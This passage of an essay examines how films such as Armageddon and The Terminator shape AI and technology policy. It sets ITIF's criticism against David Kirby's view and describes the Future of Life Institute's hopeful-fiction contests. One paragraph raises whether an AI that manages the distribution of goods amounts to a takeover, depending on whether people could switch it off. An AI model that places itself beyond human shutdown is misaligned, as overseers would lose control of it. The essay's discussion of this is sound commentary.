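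ITIF also conflated fears drawn from films with the warnings that prominent scientists were then giving about AI, which it introduced as the latest version of a "paranoia about evil machines" more than 200 years old. A senator shouldn't plan asteroid defence around *Armageddon*, but that doesn't settle whether the scientists had a point. ITIF replied to them that AI was nowhere near as sophisticated as in the films. This was true in 2016, but it was an argument about timing, and it is less convincing now that AI has advanced.

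David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, sees *Armageddon* very differently. He told MEL Magazine that scientists who advised on it and on *Deep Impact*, both released in 1998, hoped to reduce the "giggle factor" that kept people from taking asteroids seriously. He credits the films with helping to bring about public hearings. That may give the films too much credit, since astronomers had watched a comet hit Jupiter in 1994, which had already shown that such collisions happen. Kirby calls it the "WarGames Effect" when experts use a film to get a danger onto the political agenda. He compares such films to the last ghost in *A Christmas Carol*, which shows Scrooge a terrible future that he can still prevent.

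Kirby and ITIF can both be right about *Armageddon*. A film can be right that asteroids are worth worrying about and badly wrong about how to deal with them. The outcome depends on whether the politician asks an expert. Reagan did, and it took little effort. Suppose a president asks about ten films a year, each answer takes an official a week, and nine of the ten dangers turn out to be nonsense. Ten weeks of work would then have identified one real problem. If the president acted on all ten films without asking, the result would be nine foolish policies, which is the outcome ITIF fears.

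ITIF could fairly reply that even harmless questions use up attention, and that the choice of films determines which questions people ask. Ware's warning reached the president because a teenager breaking into NORAD makes a good story, and other experts presumably had warnings that no screenwriter wanted. But without films, attention would go to whatever had been in the news or had effective lobbyists, rather than to the most important dangers first.

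Fiction can also make politicians too keen on a technology. Bankston says the science-fiction writers Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle directly inspired Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space, known as "Star Wars". If Bankston is right, science fiction helped start a project that cost billions of dollars and was far ahead of what engineers could build. Weinberg would no doubt object to this as well, and a rule against taking policy from films and novels should cover it.

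### Replacing the Terminator

Some people who dislike the usual stories about AI have tried to get writers to produce different ones. The Future of Life Institute, which complained about Terminators in the press, now sponsors hopeful fiction. Emilia Javorsky of the institute told Scientific American that people can't steer towards a good future if they aren't imagining one. The institute's worldbuilding competition asks teams to design a world in which AI has turned out well. It has also backed a television script contest, first held in 2022 with the organisation Hollywood, Health & Society, and planned a free worldbuilding course.

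In one of the competition's worlds, a central AI manages the fair distribution of goods, much as the Machines do in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict". Whether such a world is a hope or a takeover depends on details that a short description leaves out, such as whether people could switch the AI off.

The article reports no test of whether any of these projects changes what people think. Its closest evidence is an MIT Media Lab study, which found that people who expect a chatbot to be manipulative tend to have more hostile conversations with it, which leads it to behave as they expected. That is a reason to care what people expect, but the study doesn't show that films gave them the expectation or that a cheerful script would remove it. The experiments with friendly robots are only mildly encouraging, since even a whole film about one left students hardly more willing to use such a robot.

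Even if the projects do change minds, that may not be a good thing. If advanced AI is dangerous, a popular series in which it looks after everyone could mislead people as badly as *The Terminator* does. The institute can answer that it also campaigns about the dangers and says people must be able to imagine risks to reduce them, but viewers who see only the series won't hear that.

A more practical difficulty for scriptwriters is that contented people are dull to watch. The script that won the first contest is set in a town where AI serves all the residents equally, and its writer added a murder to create a plot.
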